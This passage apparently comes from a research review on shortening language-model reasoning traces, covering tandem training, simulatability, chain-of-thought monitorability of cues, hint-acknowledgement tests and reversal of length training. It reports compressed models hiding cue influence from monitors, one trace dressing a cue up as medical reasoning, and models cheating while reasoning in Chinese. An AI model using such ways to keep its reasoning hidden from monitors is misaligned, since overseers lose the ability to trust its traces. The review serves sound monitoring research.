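Drift can be measured, and developers may be able to reduce it without defining what a readable trace looks like. In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) train a senior model by having it write each response together with a weaker junior model, which doesn't change. If the junior can't continue from what the senior has written, the pair is more likely to get the answer wrong, which lowers the senior's score.

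In one test, the senior was prompted in English and the junior in another language. The senior switched completely to the junior's language within 50 training updates for three of the four languages, and within 80 for Bulgarian. Accuracy stayed above what the junior achieved alone.

Jiao and colleagues applied the idea to the kind of reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Their senior and junior both start as Qwen3-4B-Instruct. For each new word, a coin flip determines which of them writes it. The reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, and GRPO, the algorithm described earlier, updates the senior using only the tokens the senior wrote. For comparison, they trained another copy with the same reward but had it write its responses alone.

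They measured how far each trained model had moved from the junior in two ways. The first is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how often two models use each token. If P is the trained model's set of token frequencies, Q is the junior's and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence defined earlier, then:

```
M   = (P + Q) / 2
JSD = ½ · D(P ‖ M) + ½ · D(Q ‖ M)
```

The divergence is zero when both models use each token with the same frequency. It was 37% lower for the tandem model than for the model that trained alone. But this measure ignores word order, so a scrambled trace would score the same as the original.

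The second measure takes order into account. The junior reads a trace from left to right, and its surprisal is the average of:

```
−log( probability the junior gives the next token, given the text so far )
```

Average surprisal was 8.6% lower for the tandem model (0.118) than for the model trained alone (0.129). It was 17% lower on one set of problems and no lower on the AIME competition problems.

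Both figures are very low, meaning the junior typically gave the next token a probability of about 88% in one case and 89% in the other. Neither model had drifted far, so the experiment can't show whether tandem training would prevent anything like Mythos 5's card-puzzle notes.

The tandem model kept nearly all the benefit of training. With four attempts per problem, it solved 54.9% and the other model solved 55.6%, a difference well within the margin of error. When each model took turns with the junior, one line at a time, the tandem pair did almost exactly as well as the tandem model alone, while the other pair scored about 6% lower than its model did alone.

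Penalizing the model directly for departing from the junior's predictions worked less well. A weak penalty had almost no effect, and a strong one reduced surprisal to 0.114, but the model then solved only 50.2% of the problems.

The model that trained alone also provides some evidence for the drift explanation. Its surprisal rose from 0.114 after 120 training steps to 0.129 after 200, although its reward had no length term. At step 120, it was slightly more predictable than the tandem model was after the same number of steps, but it solved slightly fewer problems (53.1%). Tandem training seems to balance ability and predictability better, but each step takes more computing time.

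Text that a small model can predict is not necessarily easy for a person to read. The model that trained alone overused headings, bold labels and horizontal lines, which many people would find helpful. The tandem model overused phrases that connect one step to the next.

Predictability isn't a perfect guide to what models can understand, either. Zhu and colleagues' compressed passages had about 18 times the perplexity of the originals when measured with Llama-3-8B, meaning they were much harder to predict, yet Gemini could still answer questions about them. Jiao and colleagues suggest using junior models matched to particular levels of human skill, but say that suitable models don't exist yet.

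## Does shortened reasoning still reveal what drove the answer?

An easy-to-read trace can still misrepresent what drove the answer. Shortening could make this more likely, since a model can save tokens by leaving out its reasons. The evidence so far is mixed. A model trained to be brief usually still acknowledges in its trace when something outside the question sways it. But its traces tend to be a worse guide to how it will answer similar questions, mainly because the model has become less predictable.

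### Predicting a model's answers from its trace

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested both of these things on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B. They trained each model in three ways covered earlier: with ThinkPrune's cutoff, L1's target length, and Kimi's reward for being shorter than other responses to the same question. They then ran each L1 model with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, for a total of five settings per model and 15 overall. A model's three L1 settings use the same weights and differ only in the target given in the prompt.

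They measure faithfulness by how much a trace helps a second model predict the first model's answers to similar questions. The second model sees the original question and answer, and makes each prediction twice, once without the trace and once with it.

The questions come from seven datasets. In six, the model reads a description of a person and makes a prediction, such as whether an employee will quit or a patient's breast cancer will return. In the seventh, it chooses which group of people a self-driving car should spare. Each similar question is another case from the same dataset, such as a patient who differs only in having a higher genetic risk of diabetes.

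The score, called normalized simulatability gain, is the improvement in the predictor's accuracy as a share of the largest improvement possible:

```
gain = (accuracy with trace − accuracy without trace) / (1 − accuracy without trace)
```

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, or 30%. A gain of zero means the trace didn't help, and a negative gain means it misled the predictor. The score also depends on the predictor. Lewis-Lim and colleagues used three mid-sized models because stronger ones already predict well without the trace, which leaves less room for improvement.

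In practice the gain can't reach 100%, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured this consistency by asking each question ten times and counting how often the model gave its most common answer. If the model in the example does so 91% of the time, even the best possible predictor would be right only that often, so the gain can't exceed 0.21 / 0.30 = 70%.

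The table shows the gain in each setting, followed by the model's consistency.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8%, 90.9% | 32.7%, 89.1% | 38.4%, 91.9% |
| Cutoff (ThinkPrune) | 29.6%, 91.3% | 29.0%, 87.9% | 38.5%, 91.5% |
| Group-relative (Kimi) | 33.1%, 90.9% | 23.0%, 84.9% | 29.7%, 88.8% |
| L1, 512 tokens | 30.6%, 89.4% | 24.6%, 88.0% | 21.5%, 84.7% |
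| L1, 1,000 tokens | 26.4%, 89.3% | 24.3%, 87.1% | 21.3%, 84.4% |
| L1, 3,000 tokens | 25.3%, 87.8% | 26.4%, 86.2% | 20.3%, 83.2% |

The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. The clearest exception is Qwen3-8B with Kimi's reward, whose traces became 65% shorter while the gain rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. ThinkPrune shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 42% and Olmo3-7B's by 29% with no loss.

In the last exception, Qwen3-8B with a 512-token target, the trace improved the predictors' accuracy more after training than before, but only because their accuracy without the trace fell from 68.3% to 66.5%. Their accuracy with the trace also fell, from 77.8% to 76.8%.

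### Why the traces became a worse guide

Changes in consistency seem to matter more than changes in length. Across the 15 settings, the change in gain correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency and at 0.46 with the change in trace length. With Kimi's reward, Qwen3-8B wrote about 350 tokens per trace and its gain rose, while Olmo3-7B, with a 3,000-token target, wrote nearly three times as much and its gain fell by 18 points.

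The diabetes questions described earlier show how this happens. Before training, Olmo3-7B's answers and traces both followed the patient's glucose level. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, the model predicted diabetes in 91% of its responses when the patient's glucose was in the diabetic range, about half when it was prediabetic, and a quarter when it was normal. Its traces still presented glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. Consistency on these questions fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, and the gain fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

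Training can also make a model more consistent. On a bank-marketing dataset, L1 raised Qwen3-4B's consistency from 74.7% to 83–85%, and the gain rose by about 20 points.

Some of the correlation with consistency comes from how the measure is defined. In the earlier example, if consistency falls from 91% to 85%, the maximum possible gain falls from 70% to 50%. A trace that achieves the same share of the maximum then scores 21% instead of 30%. Lewis-Lim and colleagues used this reasoning to estimate that the lower maximum accounted for more than half of the loss in 8 of the 11 settings with a loss. For Qwen3-4B with L1 targets of 512 and 1,000 tokens, it accounted for only about a quarter, so those traces probably did lose useful information.

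Three of the 15 settings are also close to duplicates, because Olmo3-7B mostly did not follow its L1 length targets. With targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, it wrote 1,231, 1,292 and 1,422 tokens per problem on MATH-500. These three settings have the largest losses in the table. L1 training also seems to have damaged this model more generally, since its MATH-500 accuracy fell from 92% to about 70%, while the ThinkPrune version scored 93%. A model that reasons worse is likely to be less consistent too, so these losses may come from a bad training run rather than from shorter reasoning.

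Whether inconsistency makes a trace unfaithful depends on what the reader wants from it. An inconsistent trace is less useful to a doctor who wants to predict how the model will judge the next patient. But it may still correctly describe why the model answered as it did for this patient, which a test based on other patients doesn't measure.

Readers most need a good explanation when a small difference between two cases changes the answer. On such pairs, the traces made the predictors two to three points less accurate even before training. In one pair, the untrained Olmo3-7B predicted no diabetes for a woman with low genetic risk, and diabetes for an otherwise identical woman with medium risk. In its trace for the first woman, the model set genetic risk aside and settled on glucose as the deciding factor. All three predictors got the second answer right without this trace, but wrongly expected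 another no after reading it. After training, the traces lowered accuracy on such pairs by a further three to eight points in 10 of the 15 settings.

### Detecting an outside influence

Monitoring for a particular influence can be easier, since a single sentence in the trace may reveal it. To test this, Lewis-Lim and colleagues added one of two kinds of cue to each question.

The first kind tests for sycophancy, where the model adjusts its answer to suit the user. The model might get a question about whether clean-energy tax credits are sound policy, along with a profile, emails or browsing history that reveal the user's politics. The second kind is a misleading sentence in a medical exam question that presents a wrong option as the one most colleagues believe or doctors most often diagnose.

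The score comes from OpenAI's 2025 evaluation work. It has to deal with the fact that a model sometimes gives the cued answer without any influence from the cue:

```
effect = P(cued answer, with cue) − P(cued answer, without cue)
needed = effect / P(cued answer, with cue)
hits   = min(1, share of cued answers that the monitor flags / needed)

score  = hits × √(correct passes without cue × correct passes with cue)
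```

A correct pass is a response that the monitor rightly leaves unflagged. Suppose a model gives the cued answer 60% of the time with the cue and 20% without it. The effect is 0.40, so the cue caused at least two-thirds of the cued answers. If the monitor flags half of the cued answers, hits is 0.5 / 0.67 = 0.75. With correct passes of 95% and 90%, the score is 0.69. A monitor that flags everything, or nothing, scores zero. A weakness of the score is that it doesn't measure whether the flagged answers are the ones the cue caused.

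For sycophancy, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its untrained version, although some of the traces were 70% shorter. Even the shortest traces began by summarising the user's views and then related the answer to them, as in "Since Greg is left leaning, he might emphasize the negative aspects". This may be because the model needs to think about the user to help with the task.

The medical cues were harder to detect after heavy compression. Detection scores fell by 0.1 or less for most trained models, but by more than 0.2 for all three models trained with the 512-token target. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

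Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the size of the loss followed how much shorter the traces were than the same model's traces before training, with a correlation of 0.68. The number of tokens in the trace doesn't explain the loss, since Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune but scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B.

After training with a 512-token target, Qwen3-8B left the cue out of its trace in 40% of cued answers, up from 6%. In one question, a teenager develops rigid muscles and a high temperature after surgery. The right treatment is dantrolene, but the cue, a sentence added to the question, points to cyproheptadine. Both versions of the model chose cyproheptadine. The untrained version gave the added sentence as its reason, while the compressed version argued for the drug on medical grounds.

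Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but presented it as support for a conclusion it had supposedly reached on medical grounds. For example, one trace reads "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". These cases rose from 11% to 37% of cued answers. They count as failures because the monitor's instructions require the trace to treat the cue as a reason for the answer. A monitor that checked only whether the trace mentioned the cue would have flagged them.

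The trained models were no more sycophantic than before, but some became easier to mislead with medical cues. Training with Kimi's reward raised the effect of the "most often diagnosed" sentence on Olmo3-7B from 0.25 to 0.39. A monitoring score wouldn't show this increase, because it measures how well the monitor detects a cue's influence, not how often the cue changes the model's answer.

Earlier studies disagree about whether length penalties make models harder to monitor. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite MacDermott and colleagues (2025), who found no consistent effect from a penalty on word count, although some of their models learned to reason in Chinese while cheating. They also cite Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), who found that a penalty on traces above a set length made models harder to monitor in simple test tasks. None of this work covers agents that carry out long tasks with tools.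 Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered a benchmark that hides harmful side tasks inside such long tasks, but even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't complete the benchmark reliably enough to test.

### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Two studies that used similar tests reached opposite conclusions about length penalties, largely because they counted different things. In this kind of test, a model answers a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as "A Stanford professor believes that the answer is D". If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researchers check whether its reasoning trace acknowledges the hint.

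Arora and Zanette ran the test on 5,000 MMLU questions, using DeepSeek-Qwen-7B and versions they had trained with increasing length penalties. A program searched the traces for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". When the original model switched its answer to the hinted one, 62% of its traces contained such a word, compared with 48% to 58% for the trained versions. The share did not fall steadily as the penalty increased. It was lowest with a mild penalty (α = 0.1) and was 52% with the strongest (α = 0.4). They give no result for a version trained without a penalty, which could show how much of the decline comes from training on maths in general.

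The two researchers who studied the side effects of length penalties used a stricter definition. A language model read each trace and counted it as faithful only if it gave the hint as a reason for the answer. A trace that said "the professor thinks the answer is X, but I must reason independently" didn't count. By this definition, faithfulness rose with the strength of the penalty in Qwen3-4B, Nemotron-Nano-8B, and Arora and Zanette's own models. When they counted any mention of the hint instead, their results for those models agreed with Arora and Zanette's, within the margin of error, for all versions but one.

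The two measures can move in opposite directions if a model drops the mentions that play no part in its decision. The figures in this table are made up, apart from the totals for mentions, which match Arora and Zanette's original model and their strongest penalty:

| Out of 100 switched answers, the trace | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the hint as a reason | 25 | 35 |
| Mentions the hint but gives other reasons | 37 | 17 |
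| Doesn't mention the hint | 38 | 48 |

Mentions of the hint fall from 62 to 52, while acknowledged reliance on it rises from 25 to 35. Acknowledged reliance is closer to what a monitor needs to know, because a trace is misleading if the model brings up the professor, promises to think independently and then agrees with the professor. But a mention still gives a suspicious reader something to investigate, and in this example more of the traces have no mention of the hint.

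The share of traces that mentioned the hint also differed considerably depending on whether the two researchers put it at the start, middle or end of the prompt. They had to try several positions before they could reproduce Arora and Zanette's figures. For most of their own tests they chose the middle, where the hint changed the most answers. Only switched answers count towards the score, so moving the hint also changes which questions the score covers.

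Inconsistency in the model's answers could distort both studies. Suppose a hint changes 100 answers, the model acknowledges it in 60 of those traces, and another 20 answers switch to the hinted option by chance. The score is 60 out of 120, or 50%. If training makes the model less consistent and 50 answers switch by chance, the score falls to 40%, even though the model acknowledges the hint just as often when the hint changes its answer. Nobody seems to have checked for this in either study. Greater inconsistency would lower both measures, so it can't explain why they diverged, but it could account for part of the fall in mentions.

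The stricter definition doesn't fully explain the difference from Lewis-Lim and colleagues, who also had their monitor look for reliance but found losses with medical cues. The amount of compression may explain part of it. The two researchers' strongest compression left Qwen3-4B's output at about 15% of its original length. In Lewis-Lim and colleagues' experiments, Kimi's reward, which avoided the large loss, cut the output of a version of the same model to 16% on MATH-500, while the 512-token target cut it to 8%.

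### Do short traces simply acknowledge more?

The two researchers considered a simple explanation for their result. Perhaps the original model already acknowledged hints more often in its shorter traces, and training just made short traces more common. In that case, training would not have changed how often the model acknowledged hints at any given length.

They tested this on Qwen3-4B by reweighting. They sorted the traces with switched answers into groups by length and calculated, for each group, how often the original model gave the hint as a reason. They then worked out what the overall rate would be if the original model's traces had the trained model's mix of lengths:

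```
expected rate = sum over length groups of
    (share of the trained model's traces in the group)
  × (original model's rate in the group)
```

Suppose half of the original model's traces are short and half are long, and it acknowledges the hint in 50% of the short ones and 30% of the long ones, or 40% overall. After training, 90% of the traces are short. If the rates for short and long traces stayed the same, the overall rate would be 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 30% = 48%. If the trained model's actual rate is 60%, the change in lengths accounts for at most 8 of the 20 extra points, and the other 12 need another explanation.

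In the real data, length left about 59% unexplained for the most heavily penalised version. At the same length, models trained with a stronger penalty acknowledged the hint more often, so training had changed more than how much they wrote. The remaining 41% isn't necessarily due to length either, because this test doesn't match the traces question by question.

The two researchers couldn't find the cause of the unexplained part. They looked for a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to faithfulness, but the one they found probably captured only whether the model mentioned the hint. The maths traces used in training didn't help either, since they contain no hints to acknowledge. One lead is that, among traces of similar length, those with more "waits" were more likely to give the hint as a reason. The researchers speculate that the model sometimes goes back and forth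 between the right answer and the hinted one, then cites the hint to decide between them.

The improvement may not continue with further compression. In every version of the model, acknowledgement was most common at roughly the same trace length and less common in shorter traces. A stronger penalty could push most traces below that length.

Training also changed how the models answered direct questions about the hint. Whenever a model switched its answer, the researchers asked it whether the hint had been a significant factor. They also asked it to confirm that it had not relied on the hint, because models tend to favour either yes or no whatever the question. When its trace had mentioned the hint, the length-trained model was more likely than the original model to admit using it. This was still true when the length-trained model was shown the original model's trace instead of its own, so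 differences between the traces don't fully explain the result.

### Visible and invisible shortcuts

A shortened trace may show that the model skipped steps, but this seems to depend on where it skipped them. Two researchers gave Qwen3-4B a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelling, "independant", and asked how many spelling mistakes it contained. The original model answered correctly 94% of the time by reciting and checking each word. After 100 training steps with a length penalty, it answered correctly 84% of the time. In half of the wrong responses, it considered the text a paragraph at a time and found no mistakes. With 100 attempts per model, a difference this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

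A monitor could catch this shortcut because the model chose its method at the start of the trace and followed it in the rest of the trace. In the earlier programming test, the traces showed no sign that code would be missing, perhaps because the model dropped it only while writing the answer.

### Thinking for longer

OpenAI varied each model's reasoning effort at the time of use and found that models were easier to monitor when they thought for longer. Its evaluations were of three kinds. Some resemble the hint tests, some test whether a monitor can tell which of a few possible methods the model used to solve a problem, and some test whether the monitor can predict a property of the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. Short traces seem most likely to cause problems in the second kind, because a monitor has to see some of the actual steps to identify a method, while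 a model can acknowledge a hint in a clause.

OpenAI also trained a series of models of different sizes, whose initial training varied a hundredfold in computing power. A developer could run a smaller model at higher effort instead of a large one at low effort, and get similar ability with a trace that is easier to monitor. The smaller model would use more computing per answer and be slightly less capable, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The size of this trade-off is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one didn't fit the pattern well.

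Developers can also keep the short trace and ask the model follow-up questions, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" This made models easier to monitor, especially at low reasoning effort, and asking repeatedly helped further. Most of the benefit came from the trace the model wrote while considering the question, which was more revealing than its reply to the user. A developer would have to generate these extra tokens only when a response needed a closer look.

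Longer traces aren't always better for monitoring, though. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained DeepSeek-Qwen-1.5B on the same maths problems with three limits on response length. The average monitoring score was 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens, 0.34 with 6,144 and 0.29 with 8,192. The difference was largest on coding questions (0.47 against 0.30) and almost absent on general ones. The model trained with the longest limit was also slightly more capable.

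Xiong and colleagues suggest that a tight limit discourages rambling. They also found that versions of a model with more predictable responses were usually easier to monitor, which fits Lewis-Lim and colleagues' finding that consistency matters. A limit of 4,096 tokens is much milder than a target of 512, so both findings could be right if mild pressure removes rambling and the reasons for the answer are lost only when the pressure is severe.

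A high score on a hint test may also be misleading. Xiong and colleagues found that in the models that were easiest to monitor, the trace and the answer both attended more to the prompt, while the answer attended less to the trace. Such a model might repeat a hint from the prompt in its trace even if the trace has little to do with its answer. Attention is only a rough guide to what influences a model, however, and a second test on Qwen3-4B eased this concern. When they altered the conclusion at the end of a trace, the versions with higher monitoring scores were generally the ones whose answers changed to match.

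### Brevity by instruction

Few studies seem to have directly tested a plain brevity prompt. None of the studies above tested whether a reasoning model that wasn't trained for brevity still acknowledges a hint in its trace when told to be concise. OpenAI's effort settings change the length of the reasoning when the model is used, but how models respond to them may depend on earlier training.

The L1 settings come closest, because for each model they compare different instructions with the same weights. When Qwen3-4B was told to think for 3,000 tokens, medical cues were nearly as easy to detect as in the untrained model. When it was told to think for 512, the detection score fell to 0.62. The instruction must have caused the difference, so an instruction can hide an influence from a monitor, at least in a model trained to follow it.

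The same instructions had a different effect on how well the traces predicted other answers. Qwen3-4B's gain was nearly the same with a 512-token target as with a 3,000-token target, and Qwen3-8B's was higher with the shorter target (30.6% versus 25.3%).

An ordinary brevity prompt might hide less of what drove the answer, because many reasoning models don't shorten their traces much when asked. Arora and Zanette found that their DeepSeek-Qwen models couldn't follow an instruction to answer in fewer than a given number of tokens. Qwen3-14B would be a better model to test, since it shortened its traces sharply when given a token budget.

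## How lasting is each change, and can it be undone?

A change can be lasting because it persists without the instruction that caused it, carries over to tasks the developer didn't train on, or resists attempts to reverse it. Trained compression persists without an instruction and usually carries over to other tasks, but it is less clear whether it resists reversal. The few relevant experiments suggest that the original length is fairly easy to restore, while accuracy and consistency may not be.

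### Persisting without the instruction

A brevity prompt stops working once someone removes it, but that person may not be the user. Many products send a system prompt with every request, and a brevity instruction there applies by default to everyone who uses the product. For example, Anthropic added a 25-word limit to Claude Code that affected users for four days, although they hadn't asked for it. Anthropic undid the change by deleting one line.

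A prompt used during training may also have effects that last after it is removed. Self-distillation is designed to produce such effects. They may also have arisen by accident in *Do Math-Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (Fang, Zha and Di, 2025), which used reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek-Qwen-7B to predict how long delays on New York's public transport would last. Some versions of the model had a prompt ending "Let's think step by step", and others had a table of past delays to consult.

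With the step-by-step prompt, the average response grew from about 900 tokens to 1,400–1,600 over 100 training steps. With the table, it shrank from about 1,700 tokens to 600–800, although that prompt didn't ask for brevity. The table may have made long reasoning unnecessary, since the model could look up a typical delay. But Fang and colleagues measured these lengths with the training prompts still in place, so the model trained with the table might write long responses again without it.

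### Carrying over to other tasks

Most of the experiments in earlier sections trained models only on maths, where a program can easily check the answers, but the effects extend to other subjects. The table shows how much two of the rewards tested by Lewis-Lim and colleagues shortened reasoning traces on maths problems and on MMLU-Redux, the broad knowledge test.

| Model | Training | MATH-500 | MMLU-Redux |
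|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Cutoff (ThinkPrune) | −60% | −63% |
| Qwen3-8B | Group-relative (Kimi) | −81% | −76% |
| Qwen3-4B | Cutoff (ThinkPrune) | −81% | −70% |
| Qwen3-4B | Group-relative (Kimi) | −84% | −78% |
| Olmo3-7B | Cutoff (ThinkPrune) | −32% | −44% |
| Olmo3-7B | Group-relative (Kimi) | −71% | −81% |

Qwen3-8B learned to do more than stay under its training cutoff of 3,000 tokens. Its traces on MMLU-Redux averaged only 1,595 tokens before training, so most of them were probably already well within the limit. Training still shortened them to an average of 588 tokens.

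Reductions in reasoning length can be much smaller on programming and long documents. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) describes a method that penalises whatever a model writes after its first correct answer. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 13,000 maths problems using two versions of it. Before reinforcement learning, one version had the model imitate its own shortest correct responses, and the other had it imitate responses without the usual closing summary.

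| Benchmark | Shortest responses | No summary |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (maths) | −36% | −50% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | −30% | −45% |
| AIME (hard maths) and GPQA-Diamond (hard science) | about −25% | about −32% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −11% | −8% |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | −12% | −14% |

The researchers attribute the small reductions in the last two rows to training only on maths. But responses to everyday questions shrank more than responses to AIME problems, so difficulty seems to matter as well as subject. A model may also have fewer chances to stop early on a programming task, because it doesn't have a correct answer until it has written the whole program.

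Wu and colleagues found a much larger effect on programming. They also trained only on maths, with a 4,000-token limit and a rule that cuts off unusually long responses to questions the model reliably gets right. DeepSeek-Qwen-7B's responses became 59% shorter on LiveCodeBench and 55% shorter on HumanEval, compared with about 75% shorter on MATH-500. Accuracy rose slightly on both programming benchmarks. The two studies used different models and very different amounts of compression, and either could explain the different results.

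A system prompt also applies to every task, but its effect on trace length can differ between tasks. "Be concise" shortened Qwen3-8B's traces on one test and lengthened them on another.

### The spelling test

The clearest sign that a model can recover a lost habit comes from the spelling test that the two researchers gave Qwen3-4B. Training with a length penalty lowered the model's accuracy from 94% to 84%. In about eight of its 16 wrong responses, the trained model had checked the text by paragraph instead of by word. It made ten more errors than the original model, so this change of method could account for most of the lost accuracy.

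When the researchers asked the compressed model to think step by step, it went back to checking every word. Training had changed the model's default method, but the old one was still available. Similarly, in their programming test, the compressed model left out the rest of the class but stopped doing so when some of that code needed changes.

This result comes from only one task and one small model, and the training may have been unusually easy to reverse. It changed the model through a small add-on, described below, and included a weak penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. Reciting words is also a simple skill, and asking the model to be careful might not restore a harder one, such as noticing a false assumption in a proof.

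Users also have to know when to ask. Someone who sees only the answer "no mistakes" has little reason to suspect that the model took a shortcut.

### Removing the change from the weights

Anyone who has kept a model's original weights can undo the training completely by going back to them. This is especially easy with a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which both Lewis-Lim and colleagues and the two researchers used. The original weights stay frozen, and training learns a small correction to add to them. For one weight matrix W:

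```
W' = W + s · B · A
```

B and A are the two small matrices that training adjusts, and s is a fixed scale. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With an adapter of rank 16, the size Lewis-Lim and colleagues used, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. Setting s to zero restores the original model exactly.

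Only people who have the adapter as a separate file or a copy of the original weights can undo the change this way. A developer can merge the adapter into the model's weights and release only the result. Users of most commercial models can't access the weights, so for them the change lasts as long as the developer keeps it.

Removing only the harmful part of the change is harder. The obvious approach is to reduce s, which moves every weight part of the way back to its original value. Liu and colleagues tried this kind of blending, as well as plain averaging, on their compressed version of Nemotron-Nano-8B, but the blends either recovered very little accuracy or made the responses much longer.

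The selective merge, which kept only the largest quarter of the weight changes, worked better. On AIME, training had cut the average response from 9,899 tokens to 3,867, and the merge raised it to 5,013. That restored about a fifth of the lost length and all of the lost accuracy, so the changes that shortened the responses may be partly separate from those that reduced accuracy. But the accuracy loss was only three points on 30 problems, so some of the recovery could be due to chance. It is also unclear whether merging restores habits such as checking results.

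### Asking for a longer trace

Models trained with L1 follow a target length in the prompt, so a user can ask them for longer reasoning without changing the weights. The table shows what happened when Lewis-Lim and colleagues did this on MMLU-Redux. Each cell gives accuracy, then average trace length in tokens.

| Model | Untrained | L1, asked for 512 | L1, asked for 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 87%, 2,221 | 79%, 399 | 84%, 2,032 |
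| Qwen3-8B | 89%, 1,595 | 75%, 235 | 84%, 1,438 |
| Olmo3-7B | 81%, 3,162 | 70%, 783 | 65%, 865 |

With the longer target, the two Qwen models wrote about 90% as much as they had before training but recovered only about two-thirds of the accuracy they had lost with the short target. The result for Qwen3-4B is more reliable, because the L1 figures for Qwen3-8B come from only 285 questions. Olmo3-7B barely lengthened its traces and became less accurate.

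With the longer target, both Qwen models were also still less consistent than before training, and their traces were still a worse guide to their answers. However, Qwen3-4B's traces again revealed medical cues nearly as well as they had before training.

A trace can return to its old length without containing the old reasoning. The L1 reward penalises responses that are too short as well as those that are too long, so the model may learn to add text just to reach the required length. The experiment also lacked a comparison model trained on the same problems without a length reward, so some of the remaining losses may come from the training in general.

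The model also has to have learned to follow the request. Aggarwal and Welleck trained with targets of up to 4,000 tokens, far fewer than some models normally write on an AIME problem. The targets in the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* went up to 16,384, but the last stage of training rewarded the model for using fewer tokens, so asking for 16,384 allows a long trace without requiring one.

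### Training the length back

Developers can also lengthen a model's reasoning through further training. Wen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *SIRI*, alternately shortened and lengthened the reasoning of the same model. They used a simple cutoff of L tokens, as in ThinkPrune, and changed L smoothly over a cycle of 640 training steps:

```
L = 12,288 + 4,096 · cos(2π · step / 640)
```

The token limit starts at 16,384, falls to 8,192 at step 320 and returns to 16,384 by step 640. The model's responses shortened and then lengthened with the limit, after a delay of 100 to 200 steps. Wen and colleagues ran three cycles. The table shows results for DeepSeek-Qwen-1.5B before training and after each half of the last cycle.

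| Benchmark | Original | After last compression | After last expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.2%, 12,333 | 40.4%, 7,093 | 43.6%, 10,049 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.5%, 12,264 | 29.6%, 6,509 | 32.2%, 9,739 |
| AMC | 61.8%, 8,449 | 74.6%, 4,700 | 75.9%, 7,396 |
| MATH-500 | 82.4%, 4,745 | 87.7%, 2,881 | 88.4%, 4,633 |

On MATH-500, the expansion restored 94% of the lost tokens but raised accuracy by less than one point, so a large share of the restored tokens were probably unnecessary. On both AIME sets, it restored just over half of the lost tokens.

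Even that probably overstates the recovery on AIME, because Wen and colleagues stopped every response at 16,384 tokens. Wu and colleagues allowed twice as many and found that the original model averaged 15,498 tokens on AIME 2024. The trained model may have stayed shorter partly because the limit still discouraged the longest responses, and partly because it solved more problems, since wrong responses tend to be longer than right ones.

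The model's rechecking also returned. "Wait" and "hold on" became rarer during compression and more common during expansion, in both right and wrong responses. The frequency of words such as "alternatively", "so" and "compute" stayed about the same, so the change in "wait" was not just a side effect of length.

The expansions restored accuracy, which makes any lasting effect of the compression harder to see. In a variant where the limit dropped suddenly to 8,192 tokens, accuracy fell sharply, then rose well above that low point when the limit returned to 16,384. Wen and colleagues recommend shortening gradually and leaving plenty of time for the expansion.

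Their compression was mild, though. At its shortest, the model still wrote about 7,000 tokens per AIME problem, whereas some of the models in the previous section wrote only a few hundred tokens on easier problems. A model compressed that much may have more trouble recovering, because further reinforcement learning can only reward long, careful responses if the model still writes some.

### The missing experiment

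No one seems to have taken a model whose reasoning was heavily shortened, trained it further without a length penalty, and measured whether its earlier reasoning habits and faithfulness return as its reasoning gets longer. SIRI comes closest, but it tracked only length, accuracy and the use of a few words, and it always kept some limit on length.

The length may well return. Wu and colleagues trained a model without a length penalty and tracked questions it had answered correctly every time from the start. Such questions don't directly affect the weights in GRPO, but the model's responses to them still grew longer, including responses to questions outside the training set. Supervised fine-tuning had the same effect.

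Wu and colleagues call this "length shift". During training, words such as "wait" and "however" became more common on both hard and easy problems. Wu and colleagues suggest that these words help the model with hard problems, and that it then uses them on easy ones too because the same weights handle both. Verbosity can therefore spread from hard problems to easy ones, much as brevity learned on maths spreads to other subjects. But their model hadn't been compressed first, so this doesn't show how quickly or fully a compressed model would recover.

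A good test would start from several levels of compression and set the token limit well above the original model's usual length. The original model would also get the same further training, because that training could change habits and faithfulness on its own. Researchers would compare traces of similar length and measure consistency separately from the detection of outside influences. In the L1 results, the Qwen models' traces had almost returned to their old length on MMLU-Redux, so a developer who checked only that length would have missed the losses in accuracy and consistency.
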